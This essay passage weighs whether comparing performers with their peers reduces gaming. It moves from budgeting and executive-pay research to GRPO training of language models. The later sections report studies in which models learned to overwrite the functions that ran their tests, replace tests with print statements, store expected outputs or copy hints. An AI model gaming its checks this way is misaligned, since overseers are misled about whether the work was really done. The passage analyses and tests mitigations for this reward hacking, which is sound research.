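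Most companies have not tried to abandon budgets. Kihn surveyed the same 28 business units of large Finnish manufacturers in 2004 and again in 2016–17, and almost all of them had kept budgeting. Fixed budgets remained common, and the use of rolling budgets grew. In the first survey, managers who used fixed budgets rated their budgeting as less successful. In the second, managers who revised their budgets during the year gave the lower ratings. With only 28 units, both results are weak, but together they give no reason to think that moving a target makes managers happier with it.

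Larger surveys also find that companies keep their budgets. Bhimani, Sivabalan and colleagues surveyed 380 firms for *Annual budgets and rolling budgets use in UK and Australian firms* and found that the annual budget was still overwhelmingly important for planning and control. Nearly a third of the firms used rolling budgets, and 75% of those that used both kinds considered them equally important. In North America, Libby and Lindsay found in 2010 that 46% of companies planned to change their budgeting within two years. According to Kihn, the changes they had in mind included consulting front-line managers, adding rolling forecasts and preparing less detailed budgets, all of which would improve a budget rather than abolish it. Nguyen, Weigel and Hiebl (2018) reviewed 32 papers on the movement and similarly concluded that many of the organisations studied would rather improve their budgets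 than drop them.

Even in the Nordic countries, where the movement is strongest, abolition is unusual. Kihn cites a survey of Norwegian banks in which 9 of the 81 that replied had no budget. The few companies that abolish theirs are therefore unlikely to be typical, and simply comparing them with other companies could mislead.

### A comparison of 201 organisations

*An Empirical Investigation of Beyond Budgeting Practices* (Matejka, Merchant and O'Grady, 2020) provides the most direct independent evidence. It compares 80 organisations that had adopted at least some of the movement's practices with 121 that had not. The adopters tended to decentralise more, allocate resources without a fixed timetable, set targets relative to others and give individuals weak incentives. Many struggled to rely less on the fixed annual budget when making decisions and less on financial measures when judging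 performance. Organisations were less likely to adopt the practices if they needed to coordinate long-term investments.

The researchers also tested whether combinations of management practices affected gaming, and they report "only weak interaction effects and associations among practices". Because this result concerns combinations of practices, it doesn't show whether the 80 adopters gamed less than the other 121 organisations, and it doesn't prove that dropping fixed targets has no effect.

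An interaction effect occurs when one practice changes the effect of another. Suppose relative targets alone would cut gaming by 2 points on some scale, and weak bonuses alone would cut it by 3. If the two together cut gaming by 9 points instead of 5, the extra 4 points are the interaction. If Beyond Budgeting worked only as a package, researchers should find large interactions among its practices, so weak interactions count somewhat against that idea.

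Studies that find no interaction between practices are only weak evidence against one, because interactions are hard to measure. Suppose researchers have 200 organisations, divided evenly into four groups according to whether they use each of two practices. To estimate the average effect of one practice, they can compare 100 organisations with 100. To estimate the interaction, they have to compare differences between groups of 50, which doubles the margin of error. They would need 800 organisations to measure the interaction as precisely as they measured the effect of one practice with 200. Measuring it is even harder if few organisations have adopted every practice.

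Asking organisations how much gaming goes on is also unreliable, because the people who game have a reason to hide it and their superiors may not know. An executive who has just abolished the budget may be inclined to believe that the change worked. Some kinds of gaming also disappear by definition. *Budgetary Gaming Behavior and its Determinants* (2016) counts spending money at the end of the year to avoid losing it, and negotiating easier targets. A company with no annual budget will report less of both, although its managers may now exaggerate the case for each new project to get it funded.

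### Too many changes at once

Even if adopters do game less, they might have gamed less before they adopted anything. Becker's heating-equipment manufacturer already believed strongly in giving employees authority, and it dropped budgets because they didn't fit that belief. Managers in such a company may never have had much reason to deceive head office. In a survey of 214 Czech and Slovak companies, *Budgetary Gaming Behavior and its Determinants* found more gaming in larger companies that were subsidiaries, and less in small firms. If small independent firms find it easier to give up budgets, the reform will look effective even if it does nothing.

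The weak individual incentives that Matejka and colleagues found among adopters are an even more likely explanation. A smaller bonus reduces the gain from reporting a false figure, whatever standard the company uses. Suppose a company pays $100 for each sale above a fixed target, and a manager feels that the risk and guilt of inventing a sale are as bad as losing $50. She comes out $50 ahead on each sale she invents. The company then replaces the target with the average of her peers and cuts the bonus to $20 a sale. Inventing a sale would now leave her $30 worse off, so she stops. She stops because of the smaller bonus, though an observer might credit the peer comparison. If the company had switched to the peer average but kept the $100 bonus, she would have gone on inventing sales.

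Handelsbanken is an extreme case, because its branch staff have no bonus to gain from a false figure. Its experience is therefore little evidence of how relative evaluation would work at a company that pays large bonuses for rank. People can still have a motive to misreport without a bonus. In Schweitzer and colleagues' experiment, students with an unpaid goal still lied about reaching it, and a branch manager may care about her place in a league table for its own sake.

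Adopters also tend to decentralise, which could increase or reduce gaming. A manager who chooses her own methods has less reason to resent her targets, but head office may know less about how she achieved her results. Sharing figures openly might reduce gaming, because colleagues may notice when hers look wrong.

### What a decisive study would need

A convincing study would measure gaming from records, beginning before the reform and using the same methods afterwards. Each way of gaming an objective leaves different traces:

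| Way of gaming | Records to examine |
| --- | --- |
| Moving results around a kink | Sales in the last days of a quarter; results bunched just above a bonus threshold |
| Influencing the standard | The gap between what managers forecast and what they then achieve |
| Exploiting a flawed measure | Cancelled orders, returned goods and loans that later default |

It would also have to separate the changes. Imagine a bank with 400 branches that currently pays bonuses against fixed targets. It could assign the branches at random to four groups of 100:

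- fixed target, existing bonus
- fixed target, smaller bonus
- average of similar branches, existing bonus
- average of similar branches, smaller bonus

If gaming fell only where the bonus shrank, the standard made no difference. If it fell in both groups that used the peer average, relative evaluation would explain some of the drop. The trial should last several years and include at least one bad year, since Becker's bank restored its fixed targets in a crisis. A long trial would also give bad loans time to default.

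Few companies would agree to this. The next best approach is to study a company that introduces the reform in some divisions before others, and compare how gaming changes in each group. Suppose the share of sales booked in the last week of the quarter falls from 30% to 20% in the reformed divisions, and from 30% to 26% in the rest. The reform's estimated effect is then a fall of 6 percentage points, because the share fell by 4 points without it. This estimate is reliable only if both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, which is doubtful when managers volunteer to go first. An accident like the Scandinavian bank's data project is more useful, because its timing had nothing to do with how much anyone was gaming.

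Supporters of Beyond Budgeting could object to a trial of separate practices because the Round Table wanted companies to adopt every principle. The objection is reasonable. A company that adds rolling forecasts but still pays a large bonus at 100% of budget has kept the main incentive to game, so its failure to improve is weak evidence against the full model. The four-group trial could address this by adding a fifth group of branches that adopts all twelve principles.

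But the objection also makes the model harder to test. Few organisations adopt every principle, and if supporters can blame each disappointment on a missing one, no case of partial adoption can count as evidence against the model. Supporters also have to explain why companies that adopt nearly all of it sometimes abandon it. And if the practices work only together, a designer who borrows the comparison with peers but leaves out the weak incentives, human judgement and other practices should not expect it to reduce gaming.

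## Does relative evaluation by itself reduce gaming at work?

Long before Beyond Budgeting took shape, Holmstrom (1982) showed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* that comparing people with their peers helps an employer only because the employer learns more about what each person did, and he concluded that "competition per se is worthless".

### What subtracting the average removes

Suppose a company has eleven similar branches, so that each branch manager has ten peers. In a simplified version of Holmstrom's setting, with an extra term for gaming, the company records one manager's output as:

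*y* = *e* + *g* + *c* + *u*

Here *e* is her effort and *g* is the amount by which she inflates the measure. The term *c* is a shock that hits every branch equally, such as a recession, and *u* is luck that affects only her branch. Variance measures how widely a quantity varies around its average, and the variances of independent quantities add. If the variance of *c* is 9 and that of *u* is 1, the noise in her result has a variance of 10.

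Subtracting the average result of her ten peers cancels *c*. Her own luck remains, with a variance of 1. Her peers' average luck also remains, but its variance is only 0.1 because good and bad luck largely offset each other across ten branches. The total variance of the noise falls from 10 to 1.1.

Less noise lets the company pay more for effort. Managers dislike pay that depends on luck, so the company has to weigh the incentive from a larger bonus against the risk it puts on them. The variance of pay grows with the square of the bonus rate. If the noise variance fell from 10 to 1.1, the company could therefore raise a bonus of $100 a unit by a factor of √(10/1.1), to about $300, without making managers' pay riskier.

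The manager's bonus is now:

*b* × (*y* − average *y* of her ten peers)

As with any straight-line bonus, a false sale that raises *g* by one unit still earns her *b*. If the company has tripled the bonus rate because noise is lower, the false sale pays three times as much as it did under the budget.

If a manager's score is her output minus the average output of her ten peers, no one can negotiate that average, but it still depends on her peers' results. When one of them produces one unit less, the average falls by 0.1 and her score rises by 0.1, although she has produced nothing more. If all eleven managers reduce their effort and their output falls by the same amount, every score stays the same.

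The company also has to choose the peers well. Suppose the ten peers operate in another region, where the shared shock has the same variance of 9 but is unrelated to hers. Subtracting their average now adds their shock to her score without removing her own. The noise rises to 10 + 9 + 0.1 = 19.1, so she would be better off with no comparison, which would leave the noise at 10.

### Less reason to hold back

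Research on companies gives some support to the idea that people game a standard less when they cannot influence it. *Performance standards in incentive contracts* (Murphy, 2000) found that companies with budgets or other internal standards were more likely to smooth their earnings than companies with external ones. Smoothing means reporting steadier profits than a company earned, usually by moving income from good periods to bad ones. A manager whose target depends on last year's profit has a reason to do this, because an unusually good year would raise the next year's target.

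The companies Murphy studied had chosen their own standards, though. He found that they used external standards when past performance was a noisy guide to present performance, so the companies with external standards may have had profits that were harder to smooth. External standards also don't have to be based on peers' performance. A company could, for example, judge its managers against its cost of capital.

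Casas-Arce, Holzhacker and colleagues (2018), in *Relative Performance Evaluation and the Ratchet Effect*, studied peers directly, using records from a European government agency whose 354 local units helped long-term unemployed people find work. The agency judged each unit mainly by how much it reduced welfare payments, and had sorted the units into 12 peer groups with similar economic conditions. Some groups were much better matched than others. In a well-matched group, the units' results rose and fell together, which suggests that they faced the same shocks.

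When the agency revised targets, it gave more weight to peers' results and less to the unit's own in well-matched groups than in poorly matched ones. Managers in well-matched groups kept working through the fourth quarter. In poorly matched groups, managers who met their targets early tended to slacken off before the year ended, according to W. P. Carey School of Business' *Year-end slacker or year-round performer?* (2018).

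The arithmetic of the ratchet effect predicts this. If a manager values next year's dollar at 90 cents and her own result determines only a fifth of next year's target, she keeps 82% of her incentive (1 − 0.9 × 0.2), compared with 10% if her result determined the whole target.

The agency did not assign units to well-matched and poorly matched peer groups at random. A unit in an unusual local economy is hard to match, and its managers might also have had other reasons to ease off in the autumn. The finding is also about effort, not honesty. A unit that reduced payments by discouraging people with valid claims would have risen in its peer group just as a unit that found them jobs would have.

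Peer information did not make the agency's targets accurate either. Units spent less than expected in 2007, so the agency demanded larger savings in 2008. By 2009 the recession had deepened and units were overspending, and the agency eased the targets for 2010. It was using each year's peer results to set the next year's targets, which researchers call relative target setting. Comparing units with their peers in the same year would have cancelled out the effect of the recession, as in the model, but a target set in advance can only reflect shocks that have already happened.

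Companies also set relative targets without a formula. Aranda, Arellano and Davila (2013), in *Ratcheting Effect and the Role of Relative Target Setting*, examined 1,105 yearly targets at 376 branches of a large European travel retailer. Regional directors set each branch's sales target by judgement after negotiating with its manager. The new target rose by about 0.73% for each percentage point by which the branch had beaten its old one. The directors also considered neighbouring branches. If a branch's old target had been 20% below its neighbours' actual sales per employee, its new target rose by about 10 percentage points more than if the two had matched.

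A manager who had talked her target down therefore could not expect to keep the whole advantage for long. After a good year, directors also raised targets by less at branches whose targets were already demanding by their neighbours' standards. But most branches that did well still had a large part of their success added to next year's target. *The Tao of target setting* (2015), an article from Davila's business school, IESE, recommends relative targets to avoid the ratchet effect. The branch study supports this only indirectly, because it measured how directors set targets and not whether staff held back.

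The retailer's bonus scheme also had thresholds. Half of the expected bonus depended on year-end profit. A branch that fell just short of 70% of its profit target received nothing from this half, one that reached 70% received 70% of it, and the payment stopped growing at 130%. Better targets did not remove the incentive to move profit across those thresholds.

In theory, peer comparison can even make the ratchet worse. Meyer and Vickers showed in *Performance Comparisons and Dynamic Incentives* that it can either help or harm incentives that develop over several years, and that the harm can outweigh the benefit of less risky pay. Suppose the eleven managers differ in lasting ability, with a variance of 1. A company that looks at one branch alone should attribute only 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%, of an unusually good result to the manager's ability, since most of it is probably luck. If the company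 compares the branch with its ten peers, it should attribute about 45% of the difference to her ability. It can then raise her target with much more confidence, so she has more reason to hide how good she is.

At the employment agency, comparison apparently had the opposite effect because much of the information it provided was about lasting local conditions rather than individual managers. If every unit in a region does well, next year will probably be good for all of them, so the agency has less need to rely on any one manager's results to predict it.

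The laboratory experiment by Charness and colleagues tested competition in the labour market, not comparison with peers, so it does not settle which of these outcomes is more common. Being able to leave an employer that raises her quota protects a worker from the ratchet, whether or not anyone compares her with her peers.

### When the whole group slows down

A manager who cannot lower her standard alone might still lower it together with her peers. The best-known evidence comes from fruit picking. *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives* (Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul, 2005) used a farm's personnel records to compare how fast people picked under two pay schemes. Under relative pay, a picker's earnings depended on how her output compared with that of the people beside her, so each extra kilo she picked reduced what they earned. Under a piece rate, she earned a set amount per kilo,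 and her speed did not affect anyone else's pay.

The average fruit picker was at least 50% more productive under the piece rate, the straight-line scheme that Jensen recommended, than under relative pay.

A purely selfish picker would not have slowed down. If she picks one kilo less while her ten neighbours carry on as before, she loses the pay for that kilo and each of them gains a little. Bandiera and colleagues concluded that pickers were taking some account of the harm they did to others, especially when they worked alongside friends. They did so only where they could watch one another, which suggests an informal agreement more than kindness. Both the fruit pickers and the lathe operators in Roy's machine shop held back to protect a standard. The operators wanted to stop management cutting the rate, and the pickers wanted to stop colleagues raising the average.

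This restraint should be harder to sustain among strangers. The managers of 354 employment offices could see one another's monthly results, but they could not watch one another work, and most probably had no friends among their peers. Branch managers at the same bank are somewhere in between. They meet and talk, but one of them could work harder without the others noticing until the results came out.

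### Pulling rivals down

According to an article in Strategic Finance, the share of companies that tie top managers' pay to performance relative to peers rose from about 20% in 2006 to 65%, and an average chief executive could earn roughly $7 million by outperforming those peers. Since chief executives of rival companies seldom work side by side or care about each other's welfare, the main danger is that they will compete too aggressively, rather than hold back as the fruit pickers did.

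Suppose a company cuts its prices and loses 10 units of profit, while each direct rival loses 15. If all its peers are direct rivals, the peer average falls by 15 and the chief executive's relative score rises by 5, although the company's owners are worse off. If only one of ten peers is a direct rival, the average falls by 1.5 and her score falls by 8.5, so she has no reason to cut prices. Sabotage should therefore be most tempting in markets with few competitors, where one company can hurt most of its peers.

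*Relative Performance Evaluation and Competitive Aggressiveness* (2022), which the Strategic Finance article summarises, looked for such behaviour at the largest American companies between 2006 and 2017. The researchers counted price cuts, lawsuits, new products and other competitive moves in news headlines, and found an average of about 33 a year per company. They also measured overlap, meaning how often the peers in a company's pay scheme had chosen that company as a peer in return. Companies with the most overlap made about 36% more moves than companies with relative pay but no overlap. Overlap also went with more advertising and lower profit margins.

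A price cut or a new product can benefit customers, and much of the case for competition rests on such benefits, so not all of this is gaming. From the owners' point of view, it is gaming if the chief executive accepts lower profits to look better beside her rivals. Lower margins are consistent with such gaming, but fierce competition could also explain them if companies in fiercer markets are more likely to name each other as peers.

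*Relative performance evaluation and strategic peer-harming disclosures* (Bloomfield, Heinle and Timmermans, 2024) found that companies that tied executive pay to share-price performance relative to peers routinely published information that lowered those peers' share prices, sometimes naming the peer. The companies appeared to target the peers whose falls would most benefit their own chief executives. This makes sense where pay depends on rank, because overtaking the company just above may raise a chief executive's pay a great deal, while harming one far below would not raise it at all.

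The harmed companies' share prices did not recover, which suggests that the information was true. Investors may have benefited from it. A peer standard can thus give executives a reason to tell the truth about other companies when doing so benefits them most, without giving them any new reason to tell the truth about their own.

Research described in ECGI's *I don’t need to improve my performance; I can just lower yours* found that companies also hired significantly more people away from the peers in their executives' pay schemes, especially highly skilled, long-serving staff. This hiring increased immediately after a company added a rival to its peer group. If the two companies had begun to need the same skills, the rival should also have hired more people from the company, but it did not.

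### What cartels reveal

If boards know that relative pay encourages sabotage, they should use it more when something else prevents sabotage. Bloomfield, Marvao and Spagnolo (2020), in *Relative Performance Evaluation, Sabotage and Collusion*, tested this with illegal cartels, whose members agree not to undercut each other. They matched records of convicted cartels to the pay schemes of 2,026 large companies from 1998 to 2014, for 22,276 yearly observations. Of these companies, 106 had belonged to a cartel at some point.

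Cartel members were about 60% more likely to compare their chief executives with a group of peers. They were about 130% more likely to do so in more concentrated industries, but the researchers found no link in less concentrated ones. This is consistent with sabotage working only when rivals are few. Cartel members also chose peers with more similar products. After the authorities broke up a cartel, its members were roughly five times as likely as usual to drop peer comparison within a year.

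Comparison with a broad share index is a useful check because fear of sabotage should not affect whether a board uses it. No company can do much harm to the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. Cartel members were no more likely than other companies to use such an index, and they did not stop using it when their cartels ended.

A board might adjust pay to suit a cartel without knowing about it, by keeping pay schemes that seem to work and dropping those that don't. In 35% of cases, according to European Commission reports, large shareholders did know of the cartel. Cartel membership predicted later use of relative pay, but relative pay was no more common among future members before they joined. This is evidence against the idea that relative pay drives companies into cartels because executives tire of competing with one another.

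The researchers could study only cartels that the authorities had caught, and a cartel changes much about a company besides its ability to harm rivals. Still, the pattern suggests that companies give up useful comparisons because they expect their executives to abuse them. Comparing with close competitors removes the most noise because they suffer the same shocks, but they are also the easiest companies to harm. Executives can't harm a distant company, but its results are a poor guide to what they could have achieved.

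### Colleagues who need each other

Inside a company, people can harm a colleague's results just by declining to help. Suppose one of the eleven managers has an idle crane that would raise another's output, and so the company's, by 3 units. Lending it would not reduce her own output, so under a fixed target or a piece rate she has no reason to refuse. Under peer comparison, lending it would raise the average of her ten peers by 0.3 and so lower her own score by 0.3.

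*Relative Target Setting and Cooperation* (Holzhacker, Kramer and colleagues, 2019) studied an industrial services company where managers had to share specialised equipment and staff to deal with bottlenecks. The company relied more on peers' results in setting targets when those results were better at filtering out noise, and less when cooperation among the managers mattered more. The study didn't observe managers refusing to share, so it is better evidence of what the company feared than of what happened. But a company has little reason to discard useful information unless it thinks using it would do damage.

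Beyond Budgeting's rewards principle partly addresses this problem by tying variable pay to shared success against outside competitors. If all eleven managers receive the same bonus when the whole company beats its rivals, the manager with the crane gains by lending it, even though she may slip in the internal league table. The managers then compete with other companies instead of each other, which creates a risk of poaching and price wars. Each manager also receives only a small share of what her own effort adds.

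Peer comparison therefore protects the standard best under fairly narrow conditions. The peers must face the same shocks, and none should be able to do the others much harm or organise a slowdown. The employment agency's well-matched groups came close to meeting these conditions, and managers there did stop holding back at the end of the year. Peer comparison suits a chief executive with three direct competitors, or a picker in a field with her friends, much less well. But even the best-matched peer group does nothing about *g*. A manager at the agency who found a way to reduce payments without helping anyone into work would have gained as much from it under peer comparison as before.

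## Does scoring a model's answers relative to one another reduce specification gaming?

Many language models now learn from a comparison much like the one between branch managers. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a program scores them, and training subtracts the average score from each, which makes above-average answers more likely and the rest less likely. We can work out the effect of this subtraction exactly for a model.

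### What subtracting a baseline changes

A language model gives each possible answer *y* a probability π(*y*), which depends on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Training aims to raise the expected reward, the sum of π(*y*) × *R*(*y*) over all possible answers. The gradient, written ∇, is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises a quantity fastest. A training program can't list every answer, so it samples a few and computes an update from each:

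(*R*(*y*) − *b*) × ∇log π(*y*)

The term ∇log π(*y*) is the change that makes answer *y* more likely. It is multiplied by the advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline *b*, so the update makes the answer more likely when the advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative.

To find what the baseline contributes on average, we can weight ∇log π(*y*) by the probability of each answer and add up the results. Since ∇log π(*y*) equals ∇π(*y*)/π(*y*), the probabilities cancel:

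Σ π(*y*) × ∇π(*y*)/π(*y*) = Σ ∇π(*y*) = ∇ Σ π(*y*) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of the model's answers always add up to 1, so changing the parameters can't change their total. If *b* is the same whichever answer the model gives, its average contribution to the update is therefore *b* × 0 = 0. The expected update still points towards higher expected reward, and the same policy still earns the most reward.

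Engineers subtract a baseline from the reward because it reduces noise in training. Suppose a model has two equally likely answers, A with a reward of 101 and B with a reward of 100, and one parameter that makes A more likely. ∇log π is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. Without a baseline, sampling A moves the parameter by 50.5 and sampling B moves it by −50, which average to 0.25. With a baseline of 100.5, either answer moves it by 0.25, so the average is the same without the noise. But if answer A earned its extra point by cheating, training still moves towards A. Peer comparison in Holmstrom's model has the same benefit and the same limit.

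### Eight answers to one prompt

Older methods usually got the baseline from a second neural network, called a critic, that learns to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which uses the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt instead. The purpose was to save memory and computing power, because the critic is typically about as large as the policy. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores in the group vary:

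advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

The group average includes the answer's own score, so this baseline depends slightly on the answer. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that this hardly matters. Subtracting the average of all eight scores gives exactly 7/8 of what subtracting the average of the other seven would give, and a slightly larger step size makes up the difference.

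Suppose a model writes eight programs for a hard coding problem. One exploits a flaw in the tests and scores 1, while the other seven are honest attempts that fail and score 0. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √7/8, or about 0.33. Each program's advantage is its score minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, so the exploit gets 2.65 and each honest failure gets −0.38. The table shows how the advantages change with the make-up of the group.

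| Group of eight | Exploit | Honest pass | Honest failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 exploit, 7 honest failures | 2.65 | – | −0.38 |
| 1 exploit, 1 honest pass, 6 honest failures | 1.73 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 7 exploits, 1 honest failure | 0.38 | – | −2.65 |
| 7 exploits, 1 honest pass | 0 | 0 | – |
| 8 exploits | 0 | – | – |

An exploit and an honest pass get the same advantage, because the tests give them the same score. If seven of the eight programs exploit the flaw and the other is an honest failure, the failure gets an advantage of −2.65, so training strongly discourages the model from trying honestly and failing. If the other program is an honest pass, every advantage is zero and training does nothing to encourage it. Every advantage is also zero when all eight programs exploit the flaw, so the scores don't push training in any direction. Similarly, when the eleven branch managers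 all slowed down together, none of them fell behind the others.

GRPO can limit specification gaming in one way, by penalizing the model for moving too far from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this training. But the penalty discourages any large change, honest or not. In an iterative version of the method, *DeepSeekMath* resets the reference to the current model at the start of each round. If the model has learned to cheat by then, the penalty discourages it from moving far from that behavior.

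Training can reinforce an exploit only after the model produces it, and a larger group of answers is more likely to contain one. If 1% of a model's answers use an exploit, a group of eight contains at least one about 8% of the time. A group of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*, contains at least one about 47% of the time. If one answer in the larger group succeeds through an exploit and the other 63 fail, it also gets an advantage of √63, or about 7.9.

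### What dividing by the spread does

The proof that a baseline changes nothing does not cover dividing by the standard deviation. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, worked out the effect for tasks where every answer scores either 0 or 1. Let *p* be the chance that the model's answer to a prompt scores 1. Simple policy-gradient training raises *p* itself, averaged over the prompts. GRPO approximately raises this quantity instead:

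2 × arcsin(√*p*)

GRPO's formula always rises when *p*, the probability that the checker marks an answer as correct, rises. If the model is flexible enough to do its best on every prompt, maximizing either the formula or *p* itself produces a policy that always gives answers the checker marks as correct. Davis and Recht saw no reason to prefer GRPO's formula, or any other, to plain *p*. Both objectives can reward gaming because *p* counts exploits as well as correct answers.

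Dividing by the standard deviation does change which prompts influence training most. GRPO's formula has a slope of 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the model's success rate on a prompt. The slope is 2 when the model succeeds half the time and 4.6 when it succeeds 5% of the time. Bay and Yearick calculated that, across 215,608 mathematics problems, the division raised the share of training signal coming from very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simplified training run, it also helped on the hardest problems, where a variant of GRPO without the division stalled. This is useful when the rare successes are legitimate. But on a problem the model can't solve, the only successes are exploits, and GRPO would probably amplify those just as much.

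Dividing by the standard deviation can also cancel a penalty for cheating. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that when a prompt has only two possible answers and the group is large, the advantage depends on which answer scores higher but not on by how much. The same is true of any group with only two different scores. Suppose one answer in a group of eight is an exploit that scores 1, and the other seven fail and score 0. If a monitor catches the exploit and halves its score to 0.5, the average and standard deviation also halve, so the exploit's advantage stays at 2.65.

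The penalty helps somewhat if the group also contains an honest pass. With one pass at 1, one penalised exploit at 0.5 and six failures at 0, the pass gets a relative score of 2.33 and the exploit gets 0.90. But because the exploit's relative score is still positive, training makes it more likely. To make it less likely, the penalty has to bring the exploit's raw score below the group average. On a problem the model can't solve, that means scoring the exploit below an honest failure.

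### Models that learned to cheat under group scoring

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small language models with GRPO on medium and hard programming problems, using groups of 16 answers. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and another 3 if it passed all its tests. The models could also overwrite the function that ran the tests, though nothing in their instructions suggested it.

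Both models tried rewriting the tests from the start, but their own programs failed the new tests. After about ten training steps they mostly went back to honest attempts, which seldom worked on such hard problems. After about 25 steps they returned to rewriting the tests, this time replacing them with print statements that could not fail. The pattern appeared in all five repetitions with each model.

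| Model and training | Cheats when it can edit the tests | Solves problems when it can't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-4-mini, could edit tests | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Phi-4-mini, could not edit tests | 2.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, could edit tests | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, could not edit tests | 1.9% | 6.8% |

All four versions learned from group-relative scores, so the difference comes from the flaw in the measure. Two newer models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, cheated 79.0% and 75.2% of the time after training with access to the tests. Wu and Tang deliberately left the tests open to make cheating easy to study, and a company could have locked them. The rates therefore don't estimate how often ordinary training produces cheating, but they show that GRPO's relative scoring offers little protection when an exploit is available.

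The models cheated more readily when honest success was rare. When the problems were easier, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, although Llama went back to cheating. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct answers could influence each training step, and the lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to cheating. This fits how group-relative scoring works, because honest passes raise the group's average and so reduce an exploit's advantage. Without honest passes, training encourages only the exploit.

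Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, found a similar link between difficulty and cheating in finished models. They planted exploits, such as a file containing the solution, in text-based games. The average cheating rate across 12 models was 17.2%, and in tests of five models, cheating generally rose as the games got harder. The study compared models, not training methods, so it doesn't show whether group-relative scoring made cheating more or less common.

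Other researchers deliberately use group-relative training to produce models that cheat. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training Llama-3.3-70B with GRPO on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong. An honest solution would fail those tests, but a program could pass by exiting before they ran or by storing the expected outputs. To train an honest model, the researchers kept GRPO and repaired the tests. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) uses RLOO, which subtracts the average score of the other answers in the group but doesn't divide by the spread. A small model trained this way learned to copy answers from hints in mathematics prompts, and failed when the researchers removed or replaced the hints. Omitting the division evidently doesn't prevent gaming either.

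Models that learn to game one task can also game others. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B exploited tests on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, 4% of the time before fine-tuning on synthetic examples and then reinforcement learning on a different task, and 41% of the time afterward. During that training the models had learned to override the program that checked their answers, but on HumanEval they stored the outputs of visible tests, so they had apparently learned something more general than a single exploit.

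### Penalising exploits before the comparison

Wu and Tang also tested a way to reduce cheating without locking the tests. Using pairs of sentences, they found a direction in the model's internal activity that separated descriptions of shortcuts from descriptions of honest approaches. During training, they reduced the reward of any answer whose activity lay further towards the shortcut side than its group's average. Cheating fell from 99.9% to 24.9% in Phi-4-mini and from 78.9% to 15.1% in Llama. Asking another AI model to spot and penalise exploits worked almost as well, with rates of 31.6% and 23.6%.

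Wu and Tang point out that the penalty has to be applied before GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the spread, or the group's statistics will not reflect it. The size of the penalty also matters. With their penalty set to 1, Phi-4-mini still cheated 84.0% of the time. At 2, the rate fell to 24.9%, and higher settings brought little further improvement.

The relative scores may explain why. A successful exploit normally earns 3.5 points, and an honest program that compiles but fails earns 0.5. For an answer one standard deviation above the average on the shortcut measure, the weaker setting cuts the exploit's reward to about 0.9 points, still more than an honest failure earns. The stronger setting cuts it to about −1.6, which is less. When success is rare, a penalty that leaves cheating slightly better rewarded than failing may accomplish very little.

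### Comparing with a reference answer

Subtracting a baseline leaves the reward as a straight line. Other methods use a comparison to bend it. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared each answer with one written by the model as it was before reinforcement learning. If the reward model gives the new answer a score of *r* and the reference answer a score of *r*₀, the training reward is:

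reward = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r* − *r*₀)))

This S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, converts the gap between two scores into a chance of preference, so the reward is the reward model's estimate of the chance that a person would prefer the new answer to the old one. Fu and colleagues call the method Preference as Reward, or PAR.

PAR's reward can never exceed 1, and it rises more and more slowly as the gap between an answer's score and the reference answers' scores grows. Raising the gap from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to the reward, whereas raising it from 5 to 6 adds only 0.004. The highest-scoring answer to any prompt still gets the largest reward, even if it is an exploit. But the policy has little incentive to gain the last few points, especially when training also penalises moving away from the original model. The policy also can't lower the reference scores, because the reference answers come from a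 model that is no longer being trained.

High scores are the least reliable. During training, Fu and colleagues compared the reward model's estimated chance that the new answers would be preferred with how often another AI model, DeepSeek-V3, actually preferred them. The two agreed fairly well until the estimate reached about 0.8, which corresponds to a score gap of only 1.4 points. Above that, a higher score did not reliably mean a better answer.

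### Is it the comparison or the limit?

PAR subtracts a reference score from the reward (centring) and limits how high it can go (bounding). Fu and colleagues tested several methods that do only one of these. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small model from Google, on about 33,000 examples with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which takes its baseline from a critic. They then used DeepSeek-V3 to compare each trained model's answers with those of the original model. The win rates below are adjusted for answer length, and 50% would mean no improvement.

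| Training reward | Win rate over the original model | Average answer length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model, no reinforcement learning | 50% | 899 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Score minus its running average, divided by its spread | 0.03% | 3,183 |
| Score limited to within one standard deviation of its running average | 0% | 3,096 |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
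| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 |

Centring alone did not help. The model trained on centred scores almost never beat the original, just like the one trained on raw scores. We would expect this from the proof about baselines.

Bounding the score gave mixed results. Rescaling it between a minimum and a maximum worked nearly as well as PAR, but clipping it failed completely, probably in part because the clipping limits followed the running average. As the model learned to earn higher scores, the ceiling rose too, so the model could keep gaining. In a separate test, a fixed ceiling on the raw score reduced gaming.

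Centring still helped once the reward was bounded. A sigmoid of the raw score did much worse than PAR, even when PAR used only one reference answer per prompt. The sigmoid is steepest at zero and almost flat far from it, so if the answers to a prompt all have raw scores of around 5, an uncentred sigmoid gives them nearly identical rewards and the model has little to learn from. Subtracting the reference score moves them to the steep part of the curve. In this experiment, then, the bound restrained gaming, and the comparison kept the bounded reward sensitive to differences between answers.

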